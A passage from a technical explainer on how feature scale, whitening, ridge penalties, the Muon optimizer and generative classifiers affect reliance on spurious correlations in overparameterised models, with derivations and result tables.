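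These experiments used a smoothed estimate of the covariance, which adjusts each variance before dividing by it. Without smoothing, whitening can enormously magnify a direction that hardly varies in the training sample. In the paper's simulations, unsmoothed whitening did badly when there were about as many noise features as examples. On the benchmarks, smoothing made no significant difference.

### Sample covariance and true covariance

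Whitening can use variances and correlations from the training sample or from the whole population of possible inputs. When there are more features than examples, these two kinds of whitening affect the minimum-norm interpolator very differently.

Whitening by the sample covariance does not change the interpolator at all. Let M be the square root of the pseudoinverse (XᵀX)†, and let Z = XM be the whitened data. Leaving out centring and a constant factor, the proof takes two lines:

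ZZᵀ = X(XᵀX)†Xᵀ = I, so the minimum-norm fit to the whitened data is Zᵀy.

In the original coordinates, this fit is MZᵀy = (XᵀX)†Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The last expression is the formula for the interpolator without whitening. The two fits agree because the minimum-norm fit is the only exact fit that is a combination of the training examples, and whitening by the sample covariance turns any such combination into another. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, make the equivalent point about training methods that rescale each gradient step by the inverse of the sample covariance, which take a different path from gradient descent but end at the same fit. Adding a constant to every variance before inverting does not change the endpoint either.

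Sample whitening changes the max-margin classifier. After unsmoothed whitening, this classifier coincides with the interpolator, as explained earlier for two equally common classes, and the same holds with many classes. Wang and colleagues' condition for the two classifiers to coincide requires a product of the centred targets and the inverse Gram matrix to be positive. When the Gram matrix is the identity, this product is a square, so the condition is met. The limit on the number of classes would then apply to the max-margin classifier too. Sample whitening also changes classifiers trained with a penalty or stopped early.

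Whitening by the true covariance Σ gives a different exact fit:

f = Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹y.

This fit minimises fᵀΣf, the average squared score on new examples. If the features are independent, this average equals the sum of the squared contributions, c₁² + … + c_d², with no division by λ. The feature weights no longer have an influence.

In practice, estimating the true covariance takes many more inputs than the labelled training set provides, although the extra inputs need no labels. Amari and colleagues used up to 100,000 unlabelled images in their network experiments. As they reduced this number, the results moved back towards those of ordinary gradient descent.

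### Why a model may need favoured features

The main objection to equalising the features is that a model with more features than examples may learn nothing without favouring some of them. In the bi-level model, each favoured feature has λ = n^(p − q − r), so equal weights mean q + r = p. Since p is above 1, the threshold for the number of classes is then at most

p + 1 − 2p = 1 − p,

which is negative. The interpolator could not learn even two classes.

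The running example had 10,000 training examples, 100 million features and a true feature with λ = 631. With two classes, the interpolator got about 92% of new examples right. Whitening by the true covariance would reduce λ to 1. The true feature's signal would then be only about 0.008 times the disturbance from all the other features, and accuracy would fall to about 50.3%. Whitening by the sample covariance would leave accuracy at about 92%, because it does not change the interpolator.

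Amari and colleagues derived the best weights for minimum-norm regression when training and test data come from the same distribution. In the notation used here, the best λ for each feature without label noise is the typical square of its contribution to the true pattern. Features that matter more should therefore have larger weights, and equal weights are best only if all features matter equally. Amari and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" result because the true contributions are usually unknown.

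Equal weights, by contrast, minimise the error that random noise in the labels adds. This added error is at least σ²/(d/n − 1), where σ² is now the variance of the label noise. The bound equals σ² when there are twice as many features as examples. When the labels are noisy and some features matter more than others, the best weights can lie between the two extremes. These results assume that the largest and smallest variances differ by a bounded factor, which excludes the strong favouring in the bi-level model.

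*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an extreme case of the objection. If there are at least as many features as training and test examples combined, whitening all the examples together makes every pair of them orthogonal. The minimum-norm classifier scores a test example using its inner products with the training examples, which are now all zero, so every class gets a score of zero. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, linear models and simple networks did no better than chance.

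Whitening with statistics from the training examples alone, which is the usual practice, left accuracy above chance but below that of models trained without whitening. This is consistent with the proof that sample whitening leaves the interpolator unchanged, because Wadia and colleagues stopped training their linear models when validation error was lowest. Under gradient descent on squared loss, the coefficient along a direction with variance λ reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of its final value by time t. When the coefficient for λ = 9 has reached 90% of its final value, the one for λ = 1 has reached only 23%. Stopping early helps if the low-variance directions contain mostly noise, and whitening removes this advantage.

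Even with roughly ten times as many examples as input features, simple networks trained on whitened CIFAR-10 images had about 20% lower accuracy. This is consistent with the Waterbirds results, because Wadia and colleagues tested on data like the training data, while worst-group accuracy measures performance where the spurious correlation fails.

### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of squared coefficients. For independent features, it recovers about λ/(λ + κ) of a pattern carried by a single feature. The same expression applies to exact fits, but here κ also grows with the penalty. At κ = 1, ridge regression recovers 90% of the pattern for a feature with λ = 9 and 50% for a feature with λ = 1. At κ = 9, it recovers 50% and 10%. A stronger penalty weakens both features but makes the favoured one relatively more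 important.

Bombari and Mondelli calculated how this affects spurious features. Their swapping test, described earlier, expresses reliance as a covariance between the original label and the model's output. For linear regression with many features, this covariance is close to

θᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹PΣθ,

where θ holds the true coefficients, which are zero for all spurious features, and P keeps only the spurious part of a vector.

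With one core feature, one spurious feature and unlimited data, the formula is simple enough to evaluate by hand. Suppose the label equals the core feature, which has variance 1, and its correlation with the spurious feature is 0.8. If the spurious feature has weight γ, the covariance is

0.64γ²κ / ((1 + κ)(γ² + κ) − 0.64γ²).

| κ | Spurious weight 0.2 | Spurious weight 1 | Spurious weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
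| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

For comparison, a model whose output was the unscaled spurious feature would have a covariance of 0.8. With almost no penalty, the scale of the spurious feature hardly affects the model's reliance on it. As the penalty grows, reliance rises to a peak, which is much higher when the feature's scale is larger. Reliance then falls, but only because a very strong penalty shrinks all the model's outputs.

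Choosing the penalty by ordinary test error tends to leave some reliance on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough examples per feature and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance still rises with the penalty. The spurious feature improves predictions as long as its correlation with the label holds. In their experiments with artificial data and coloured digits, raising the penalty when it was about 0.1 reduced test error and increased reliance.

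Setting the penalty to zero does not solve the problem for overparameterised models, because the hidden penalty described earlier remains. Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. These networks still relied substantially on the spurious features when there was almost no penalty.

In another experiment with the boats and trucks, the researchers whitened only the background, to varying degrees, and kept the penalty fixed. The more they whitened the background, the less the regression relied on it. This is direct evidence for the role of scale, because whitening made the background's variance less concentrated in a few directions, while its total variance was excluded from the comparison. Test error on ordinary photographs rose, as expected from the trade-off.

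### Training methods that learn features more evenly

The optimizer Muon changes the training steps without changing the data. Networks store most of their weights in matrices, and the gradient for each matrix mixes patterns of different strengths. Muon makes these strengths roughly equal before each step. Dragutinović and colleagues note that developers have used it to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4.

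In networks without non-linearities, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, so a pattern of strength 9 takes a ninth as long as one of strength 1. Under a simplified version of Muon, the learned strength of each pattern at time t is the smaller of t² and s. Both patterns therefore reach strength 1 at time 1. The weaker pattern is then fully learned, while the stronger one keeps growing until it reaches strength 9 at time 3.

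The experiment with a spurious pixel for each of the ten digits suggests that this evenness can help or hurt. On plain digits, Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches, did better when it was faint. SGD also did better on images with a different digit's pixel when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

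In both networks, a linear classifier could recover either feature perfectly from the last hidden layer. Muon therefore changed how much the predictions relied on each feature, without removing either from the network. The comparison used each method's highest accuracy on plain digits during training. Choosing to stop training at that point would have required knowing that the pixel was spurious.

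Other tasks in the same paper show a drawback of learning everything at once. A small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. After training with SGD, it could also count in a step size it had never seen, but after training with Muon it could not. SGD lost this advantage when the researchers added standard transformer components or used cross-entropy loss. All the experiments were small, so they give little indication of how Muon affects large language models.

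The learning rate may also matter. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates made networks more robust on a range of artificial and natural datasets. They link this effect to confident mistakes on minority examples during training.

### Modelling the whole input

A more radical change is to train the model on a different task. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the input and can stop learning once a few features are enough. A generative classifier learns what inputs of each class look like, then picks the class under which a new input is most probable. It has to model the core features even if the spurious ones alone would predict the training labels.

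Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two approaches, tuning both without group labels.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, generative | Average, ordinary | Average, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Online comments | 53.3% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

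The generative classifiers did better on the worst group each time, but on the online comments their average accuracy was almost 11 points lower. The two approaches used different kinds of network, so the training task may not explain the whole difference.

In the linear case, the generative approach is closely related to whitening. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method that Li and colleagues analyse for Gaussian data, multiplies the difference between the class averages by the inverse of the covariance within each class. This method ignores the scale of the features and gives more weight to those that vary little within a class. For the low-noise model with σ² = 0.01 and ρ = 0.8, it relies about 46 times as much on the core feature as on the spurious one, the same ratio as in the limits for whitened data.

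### What each method assumes

Each method helps only if the spurious features have certain properties.

| Method | Assumption about the spurious features |
|---|---|
| Whitening | They lie along high-variance directions, and the core features can do without a large scale |
| Standardisation | Their advantage comes from the scale of individual features rather than from correlations |
| Whitening the background only | Someone can mark the spurious part of each input |
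| Weaker ridge penalty | They add no information about the label once the core features are known |
| Muon instead of SGD | They are stronger than the core features |
| Generative classifier | They match the label less consistently than the core features do |

A method can do harm when one of its assumptions is wrong. Suppose that, in the example with λ values of 9 and 1, the favoured feature is the core one and the other feature reverses. The minimum-norm classifier is still right, with a score of 0.8, but standardisation reduces the score to 0.

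Discarding majority examples requires group labels but no assumption about scale. Margin control does not need group labels, but it assumes that the core feature supports about the same margin on every example. Checking whether a method has weakened the right feature requires examples in which the spurious correlation fails.
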